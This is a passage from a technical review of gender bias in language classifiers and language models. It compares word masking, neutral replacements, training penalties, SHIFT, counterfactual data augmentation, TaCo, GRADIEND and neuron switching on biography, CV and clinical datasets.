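Some words that seem neutral on their own signal gender partly through the phrases they appear in. "Air" was among the strongest male words in the obituaries, so Saran and George examined the phrases around it. In men's obituaries, 64% of its occurrences were in military phrases such as "air force", compared with 10% in women's. "World" similarly signals gender partly because it appears in "world war". Saran and George report that war phrases make up 56% of its occurrences in men's obituaries, but they seem to have counted "world war ii" twice, once under its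 own name and once under "world war". The true share is probably about 28%. Masking "air" everywhere would damage phrases such as "fresh air" for no benefit, so if it is masked at all, it is better to mask the whole military phrase.

A language model may guess a person's gender from a cue that doesn't accurately predict it. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models the social histories of 958 French patients, with the gendered wording neutralised. The models tended to guess "man" for retired people and for people who used tobacco or alcohol, and "woman" for students and homemakers. The study measured how far the guesses leaned towards either gender, not how often they were right. Even a wrong guess can bias a decision, but measuring how much gender signal remains in the text requires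 comparing the guesses with the patients' recorded gender.

### How a neutral replacement becomes a cue

After Saran and George replaced both "actor" and "actress" with the gender-neutral "performer", the classifier used "performer" as a female cue, though a weaker one than "actress" had been (a coefficient of −6.5, compared with −26.3). They suggest that the classifier learned to treat "performer" as a stand-in for "actress".

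It can't do so directly, because "performer" also replaces "actor". A likelier explanation is that acting is a commoner career among the women in the data than among the men. Take 1,000 invented biographies:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All biographies | 170 | 830 |
| Actors and actresses | 25 | 40 |
| Share who act | 15% | 5% |

Before the replacement, "actress" almost certainly refers to a woman. Afterwards, 25 of the 65 performers (38%) are women, compared with 17% of everyone in the data. A person described as a "performer" is therefore still much more likely than average to be a woman, because the replacement doesn't change the share of women in the occupation.

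In the German CVs, Leininger and colleagues replaced both "Fachmann" (a male specialist) and "Fachfrau" (a female one) with the merged form "Fach-mann/-frau". The merged form became a male cue in the CVs from GPT-4o-mini, while the neutral word "Fachkraft" was a female cue in the CVs from all three models. The merged form probably became a male cue because GPT-4o-mini tended to write "Fachmann" for men but "Fachkraft", rather than "Fachfrau", for women, so the merged form mostly replaced "Fachmann". Replacing "Fachkraft" with the same merged form would remove this difference. A replacement table should therefore group all the words writers use for one role, including neutral ones.

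A placeholder for names can still carry some gender signal. In the recommendation letters, the word "identifier", which replaces some names, was slightly more common in letters about women. The difference is small, but changing the word list would not remove it. After masking, it is worth checking whether each replacement occurs equally often in texts about women and men.

### The floor set by the task

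If a model has to predict occupation, the text must still reveal occupation, which itself predicts gender. Suppose a dataset has 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 surgeons, 85 of them men. Someone who knows only each person's job can guess "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon and be right for 175 of the 200 people, or 87.5%.

For any number of occupations, the best accuracy from occupation alone is:

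floor = Σ P(occupation) × (the larger of the shares of women and men in that occupation)

Jourdan and colleagues put this figure at 62% for the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. If the masked text still identifies every person's job correctly, the best possible gender classifier must therefore be at least 62% accurate on it. A lower score would mean that the masking had destroyed some information about occupation. Real occupation classifiers make mistakes, so the minimum for a working system may be somewhat lower.

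Accuracy on the biographies is well above this floor. Jourdan and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict gender from them and reached 99% with the original text. It still reached 90% after they replaced first names with "Sam" and neutralised the gendered words. Occupation alone would give 62%, so most of the improvement over guessing at 90% accuracy comes from other cues.

This 90% doesn't contradict the 68.2% that De-Arteaga and colleagues measured on their balanced sample, where occupation didn't help predict gender and the floor was 50%. They also used a weaker model and far less training text. A leakage score is meaningful only alongside the floor for its own dataset. Balancing the test by occupation is the cleanest way to separate the signal that the task requires from the rest.

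Leakage also does not show that a model treats women and men differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues' occupation classifier gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations where it correctly identified women and men about equally often.

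## What masking does to a model's bias and accuracy, and how other methods compare

To find out whether masking makes a model fairer, researchers compare how well it does its task for women and for men. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for 28 occupations, using 397,340 biographies. The occupations range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and half of the biographies have 72 tokens or fewer. They used about 99,000 biographies, a quarter of the total, as the test set.

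They built three classifiers of increasing complexity:

- The bag-of-words classifier records which words occur in a biography, ignores their order, and adds up a score for each occupation.
- The word-embedding classifier averages the embeddings of all the words in a biography and scores the average.
- The neural network reads the words in order, in both directions, and gives each one an attention weight that controls how much it contributes to the prediction.

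They trained each one both with and without the gendered words.

### The true-positive-rate gap

The true positive rate (TPR) for an occupation is the share of its members whom the classifier labels correctly. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated it separately for women and men and took the difference:

TPR(g, y) = P(predicted occupation is y | gender is g, true occupation is y)

gap(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y)

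When the gendered words were visible, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the men who were surgeons and 54.5% of the women, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, but a smaller share of the surgeons the classifier found:

(0.146 × 0.545) ÷ (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%

When a classifier recognises the rarer gender less often, that gender's share of the people it finds always falls. If a second classifier with the same error rates searched only among the surgeons the first one found, women would make up about 9% of its results. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds, in which the gap between recognition rates for women and men depended on the current share of women, and the imbalance grew over time.

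Next they checked whether the gaps follow existing imbalances, by correlating each occupation's gap with its share of women:

| Classifier | Correlation, gendered words visible | Correlation, gendered words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

All three classifiers tended to recognise women better in occupations with many women and men better in occupations with many men. Deleting the gendered words weakened this pattern but left most of it in place. Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same.

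The correlation measures how closely the gaps follow the share of women, not how large they are, so halving every gap would leave it unchanged. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) measured the size of the gaps for a simple one-layer neural network on the same biographies. They squared the gap for each occupation, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Deleting names and pronouns lowered this figure from 0.173 to 0.111, a fall of 36%. The largest gap for any occupation fell from 51 percentage points to 38.5. The average true positive rate across occupations fell only from 78.8% to 78.5%.

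Masking reduced accuracy so little because few predictions depended on the gendered words. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gendered words, such as "she" and "he". This changed 5.5% of the bag-of-words classifier's predictions, 4.6% of the neural network's and 12.2% of the word-embedding classifier's. Some changes corrected stereotyped mistakes. The bag-of-words classifier had labelled some female rappers as models and some male paralegals as attorneys, and classified them correctly only after the swap.

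### Substitutes for the deleted words

The neural network relied more on other words when it was trained without pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the words that best predicted gender in the masked biographies, such as "women", "husband" and "mother", and compared how much attention the occupation classifier gave them when trained with and without pronouns. Training without pronouns increased its attention to "women" in every occupation, and somewhat increased its attention to "wife" and "husband". Attention is an imperfect guide to what determines a prediction, but one would expect this shift when a strong cue disappears.

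When the test biographies still contained "she", the network trained without the word gave it much more attention than the network trained with it. This is probably because both networks started from ready-made word embeddings, in which "she" resembles words such as "mother". A network that learns to use "mother" therefore also learns something about "she", so masking only the training text can increase the network's attention to the masked word.

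#### A training penalty on top of masking

Romanov and colleagues tried to reduce the remaining gap by changing the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

In one version, they sorted people's names into clusters with similar embeddings, which largely reflect gender and ethnic background. The penalty grows when the classifier gives the right occupation a higher probability for people in one cluster than in another. The names appear only in the loss, so the finished classifier doesn't need them. For each kind of text, the table gives the version of this penalty that produced the smallest overall gap:

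| Method | Size of gaps | Largest gap | Average true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.173 | 0.511 | 78.8% |
| Penalty only | 0.165 | 0.486 | 78.1% |
| Masking only | 0.111 | 0.385 | 78.5% |
| Masking and penalty | 0.107 | 0.383 | 78.2% |

Masking reduced the gaps nearly eight times as much as the penalty did, with a smaller loss of accuracy. After masking, the penalty helped only half as much as before, probably because masking had already removed most of the information it targets. Doubling the penalty's strength brought the figure back up to 0.112. One advantage of the penalty is that it isn't limited to gender. It also slightly reduced the gap between white and non-white people, as inferred from their names.

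#### Longer lists

Removing more words may reduce bias more than adding a penalty does. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, finetuned BERT on biographies without pronouns. Balancing the number of women and men in each occupation made no difference. They then searched the vocabulary for frequent words whose BERT embeddings were close to those of "he" and "she", checked by hand that these words related to gender, and removed the top 75. The gap between BERT's true positive rates for women and men then shrank in every occupation.

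Baksi and colleagues conclude that the finetuning data matters more than the original training, but one of their results complicates this. A version of BERT that started from random weights, with no original training, showed almost no bias after the 75 words were removed. Some of the bias that remained in ordinary BERT therefore probably came from its original training, which no change to the biographies can undo.

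### Nurses and professors

In another experiment on the same biographies, limited to nurses and professors, deleting a few words seemed to solve the problem almost completely. The experiment came from research on SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for removing unwanted information inside a model. Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024).

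They trained a probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal representations as input instead of the text. In the training data, gender coincided perfectly with occupation, so the probe could do equally well by learning either one. In the test data, the two were unrelated, so a probe that had learned only gender would be right about half the time. This one was right 63% of the time.

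SHIFT then corrects the probe in these steps:

1. Break the model's internal activity into features, using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to describe the activity as a combination of a few features at a time, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.
2. Estimate how much each feature affects the probe's accuracy.
3. Have a person inspect the most influential features and judge which ones are irrelevant to the occupation.
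4. Switch those features off.
5. Optionally, train the probe further.

Other researchers later compared this with deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training the probe:

| Method | Accuracy on balanced data | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63% | – |
| SHIFT, 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 76% |
| SHIFT, only the 10 features next to the input | 85.6% | 72.3% |
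| SHIFT, followed by further training | 93% | – |
| Words deleted, probe on layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93% | – |

Deletion's 93.7% is impressive, but it isn't directly comparable with SHIFT's result. It came from a probe on the model's first layer, which is closer to the individual words, while SHIFT's probe was on the fourth. On the fourth layer, deletion reached 86.5%, slightly less than SHIFT without further training. Choosing the layer by its score on balanced data also uses information that the experiment is supposed to withhold.

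Ten of the 55 features lie directly after the model's input, where each position mainly represents the token itself. Switching off those ten produced most of SHIFT's improvement (third row), so SHIFT may have succeeded here largely by doing the same thing as a word list.

#### Why 28 occupations are harder

Deleting gendered words was nearly enough for nurses and professors because almost any biography makes clear which of the two it describes. Implicit cues to gender remain, but they are much weaker evidence of occupation than words such as "intensive care" or "PhD". With 28 occupations, the classifier also has to distinguish surgeons from physicians and paralegals from attorneys, whose biographies share most of their vocabulary.

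A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence for an occupation with more men over one with fewer, then converts the total into a probability with 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)). The leftover gender cues in a woman's biography subtract 0.5 from the total.

| Choice | Evidence from job words | Probability without gender cues | Probability with gender cues |
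|---|---|---|---|
| Professor or nurse | 4.0 | 98% | 97% |
| Surgeon or physician | 0.3 | 57% | 45% |

The same cues leave the first answer unchanged but reverse the second. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that their classifiers may use gender in this way to separate similar occupations with very different shares of women.

The two experiments also measure different things. A model can have high accuracy on balanced data and still be less accurate for some groups, as the 89.2% accuracy for the worst-served group shows.

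#### What SHIFT might find that a list does not

A word list works only when someone already knows which cue to remove. SHIFT starts by finding the features that influence the prediction, so it can reveal a cue that nobody thought to list. Gender in biographies is a poor test of this advantage because people already know to look for words like "she".

This reply is limited because the experiment can't show whether SHIFT works where deleting words fails. If SHIFT succeeded on the biographies only by removing the representations of a few words, it might also fail on cues spread across a whole text. Switching off only the features beyond the input raised overall accuracy to 84%, but accuracy for the worst-served group was 58.5%, so switching off these more abstract features was not enough by itself. Answering the question would require a task where removing words is known to be inadequate.

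### What masking costs

Masking can lose information even when average accuracy falls only slightly. In a biography, it can even make a true statement false. Deleting the gendered words from "She was the department's first female surgeon" leaves "was the department's first surgeon", which is a different claim. Replacing them with a mask token avoids the false statement but still hides what the person achieved.

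In medicine, the masked word may be the most important one. A doctor seeing a 30-year-old woman with severe abdominal pain has to consider an ectopic pregnancy, but a model given only "a 30-year-old [MASK]" has less information pointing to that diagnosis. Schaefer and Roberts left patients' pronouns unchanged for this reason.

Masking also removes information about who did what. In "Maria told David that she had got the job", the pronoun shows that Maria got it. After masking, the sentence reads "[MASK] told [MASK] that [MASK] had got the job", and either person could have got it. Labels such as "Person 1" and "Person 2" would keep the two apart without stating their gender, but assigning them requires coreference resolution. Information about who did what is usually unnecessary for classifying occupations, but it is necessary for summarising a legal dispute or a family history.

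#### The objection to hiding true information

Some critics object to masking altogether, arguing that a dataset that reflects reality isn't biased and that hiding part of it makes a model worse at dealing with the hidden part. If people don't want a model to act on a fact, these critics say, it should learn the fact and also learn not to act on it. They add that a model has to be able to recognise a disadvantage to help correct it.

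De-Arteaga and colleagues could measure the gap only because they kept the gender labels they hid from the classifier, and a company that deleted all record of gender could not check its system for such a gap. Their network's unusual attention to "she" also shows that a model may handle a word badly when that word was missing from its training text.

But the objection applies mainly to general-purpose models. An occupation classifier only chooses one of 28 labels, so it has no other use for knowledge about gender. Masking at inference doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can still use gender in any text where gendered words are left unmasked. The alternative of telling models to disregard gender is also unproven. When Hoffstedde and colleagues tried this with CVs, the instruction made no significant difference.

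#### Knowledge about gender and bias about gender

The objection is more serious when researchers change the model itself. *DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) introduces a benchmark to detect the damage. It contains 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word masked. In 984 of them, another word settles the gender, as "queen" does in "The queen said that [MASK] would abdicate". The other 1,522 have no such clue. A good model should strongly favour one gender in the first kind of sentence and neither in the second.

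For each sentence, they took the probability of the model's most likely male word and that of its most likely female word, and calculated the difference between them, ignoring the sign. This gives three scores, usually written as percentages:

- gender-specific score = average difference in sentences that settle the gender
- gender-neutral score = 1 − average difference in sentences that don't
- gender invariance score = 2 × specific × neutral ÷ (specific + neutral)

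The last formula is a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A person scored 93.9 on the task, while the best model, XLNet-large, scored 70.0.

The combined score reveals a failure that improves scores on ordinary bias tests. Thakur and colleagues' naive masking seems to have taught BERT to always answer "person", which brought its CrowS-Pairs score close to the ideal. On DiFair, a model that did this would have a neutral score of 100 but specific and combined scores of 0.

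The specific score is also flawed, because it ignores the sign of the difference. A model that confidently answered "he" after "queen" would score as well as one that answered "she" just as confidently. The score measures how strongly a model prefers one pronoun in these sentences, and only indirectly whether that pronoun is correct.

### Methods that do more than hide words

Four other methods leave gendered words in the text or act on something besides the text. Each needs more than a list:

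| Method | What it changes | What it needs that a word list does not |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping genders | Training text | A counterpart for every gendered word, and training on the extra text |
| TaCo | Internal representation of each text | Access to the representations, a gender label for each training text, and a new final classifier |
| GRADIEND | Weights | Access to the weights, first names sorted by gender, and thousands of sentences that link a name to a pronoun |
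| Neuron masking | Activity of selected neurons | Access to the neurons while the model runs, and example sentences for each gender |

None of the four is available to someone who can reach a model only through a chat window.

#### Swapping genders in the data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each training text with the genders reversed. The copy of Mrs Adeyemi's biography would begin "Mr Adeyemi is a nurse. He trained in Leeds". Because both versions have the same occupation, "she" no longer helps to predict it. The model can still use gender where it matters, which is the main advantage over masking. Implicit cues are a problem for both methods, since "ballet" appears in both versions and remains linked to nursing.

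Zakizadeh and colleagues tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa with this training:

| Model | Training | Gender-specific score | Gender-neutral score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Original | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| BERT-base | With swapped copies | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | Original | 58.0 | 73.4 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | With swapped copies | 32.8 | 82.6 | 46.9 |

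Both models became much more neutral when the text left gender open, but they also became much less decisive when the text made gender clear. The second change is surprising because a consistent swap changes "queen" to "king" along with the pronoun, which should preserve the link between them. Careless swapping could break such links, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

Zakizadeh and colleagues repeated McMilin's test of dates and found that earlier years made most of the original models less neutral. Training on swapped text largely removed this effect, which was its one clear benefit.

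#### Erasing gender from internal representations

TaCo, the method of Jourdan and colleagues, leaves the biography intact and removes gender from the model's final representation of it, just before the model predicts an occupation. It works as follows:

1. Collect the final representations of all the training biographies in a matrix A, with one row for each biography.
2. Approximate A as the product of two smaller matrices, A ≈ UW. Each column of U is a "concept", meaning a pattern that is stronger in some biographies than in others. They used 20 concepts.
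3. Train one classifier to predict gender from the representations and another to predict occupation.
4. Vary each concept and measure how much the output of each classifier changes.
5. Delete the concepts that matter most for gender relative to occupation, and train a new occupation classifier on what remains.

In RoBERTa, one concept had an importance of 32% for gender and only 5% for occupation, so deleting it removes little information about occupation. The words associated with it included "he" and "she". Another concept had an importance of 16% for gender and 12% for occupation, and reflected professions with an unequal gender mix, such as dietitian and software engineer. Deleting this concept also removes useful information about occupation.

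Jourdan and colleagues compared TaCo with masking by training a small neural network to recover gender from the representations. For the same loss of occupation accuracy, TaCo hid gender better than masking did. They argue that no classifier can recover what TaCo deletes. This is true of the deleted concepts, but the remaining ones can carry gender too. A concept that mainly concerned professors still had an importance of 12% for predicting gender. The comparison also doesn't show how much TaCo narrows the true-positive-rate gap.

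#### Changing the weights

GRADIEND, which Drechsel and Herbold published in 2025, finds a direction in which to move a model's weights. It relies on gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the loss:

1. Take a sentence with a first name and a masked pronoun, such as "Alice explained the vision as best [MASK] could."
2. Calculate the gradient with "she" as the right answer, then with "he", and subtract one from the other. Changes that would help with any pronoun cancel out, which leaves mostly those related to gender.
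3. Train a small network to compress the gradient for the right pronoun into a single number, h, and to reconstruct the difference from it. In their tests, h settled near +1 for one gender and −1 for the other.
4. Choose a value of h and a step size α, and update the model: new weights = old weights + α × reconstruction(h).

They tried 240 combinations of h and α for each model and kept the one that best balanced women's and men's names without harming other predictions. In BERT-large, the StereoSet stereotype score fell from 61.3 to 55.7, where 50 is ideal, and the language score fell only from 82.9 to 81.6. But in BERT-base, the stereotype score fell only from 61.2 to 60.5, well within the margin of error.

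The study's margins of error may be its most useful part. On CrowS-Pairs they were about ±6 points, larger than most of the gains that other studies report for neutral rewriting on this benchmark. None of the methods tested, including gender swapping, produced a significant improvement on CrowS-Pairs. GRADIEND did better when combined with INLP, an older method that repeatedly finds and removes the directions in a model's representations that best reveal gender. Together they significantly improved the stereotype score in all four models.

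Gender-tuning also changes the weights, but it does so through ordinary finetuning.

#### Switching off neurons

Masking a neuron means setting its output to zero while the model runs. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for neurons tied to feminine, masculine or neutral wording in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It compared how strongly and how often each neuron responded to sentences of each kind, and selected only neurons that clearly favoured one kind. Most of these were in the earliest layers.

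They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in a given gender, and switched off the neurons for the other two kinds. When Llama 3.1 was asked for feminine sentences, the share of feminine words rose by 0.89 percentage points and the share of masculine words fell by 0.33. The rise amounts to about one extra feminine word in every five or six 20-word sentences. Most of the other shifts were smaller.

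Human ratings suggest a larger effect. Two raters found that 85% and 87% of the ordinary rewrites had the right gender, compared with 99% and 94% after the intervention. They disagreed about whether it preserved the meaning. One thought it did in every case, while the other found that the share of rewrites that kept their meaning fell from 93% to 86%. The experiment shows that switching off neurons can help a model follow an instruction about gender, but it doesn't test whether the model becomes less stereotyped without such an instruction.

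Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested that directly. They identified the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers in Llama 3.1, for example about the gender of a "nurturing person", and switched off the top 10 or 50. They measured the effect on stereotyped questions and on factual ones, where a word such as "woman" settles the answer:

| Neurons switched off | Stereotyped answer | Opposite gender | Neutral word | Correct answer to factual questions |
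|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 26.4% | 10.0% | 90.1% |
| 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% | 79.9% |

The figures are average probabilities. Turning off 50 neurons made both stereotyped answers and correct answers to factual questions much less likely. The model shifted towards a neutral word rather than the opposite gender. Turning off 10 neurons did little damage to accuracy but also reduced bias only a little.

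Veloso and Schütze conclude that the same parts of the model handle facts and stereotypes about gender, so switching off neurons is an unreliable way to reduce bias. The 50-neuron version would have seemed successful on a test with only stereotyped questions. Any method that changes a model also needs testing on sentences in which the gender is known.
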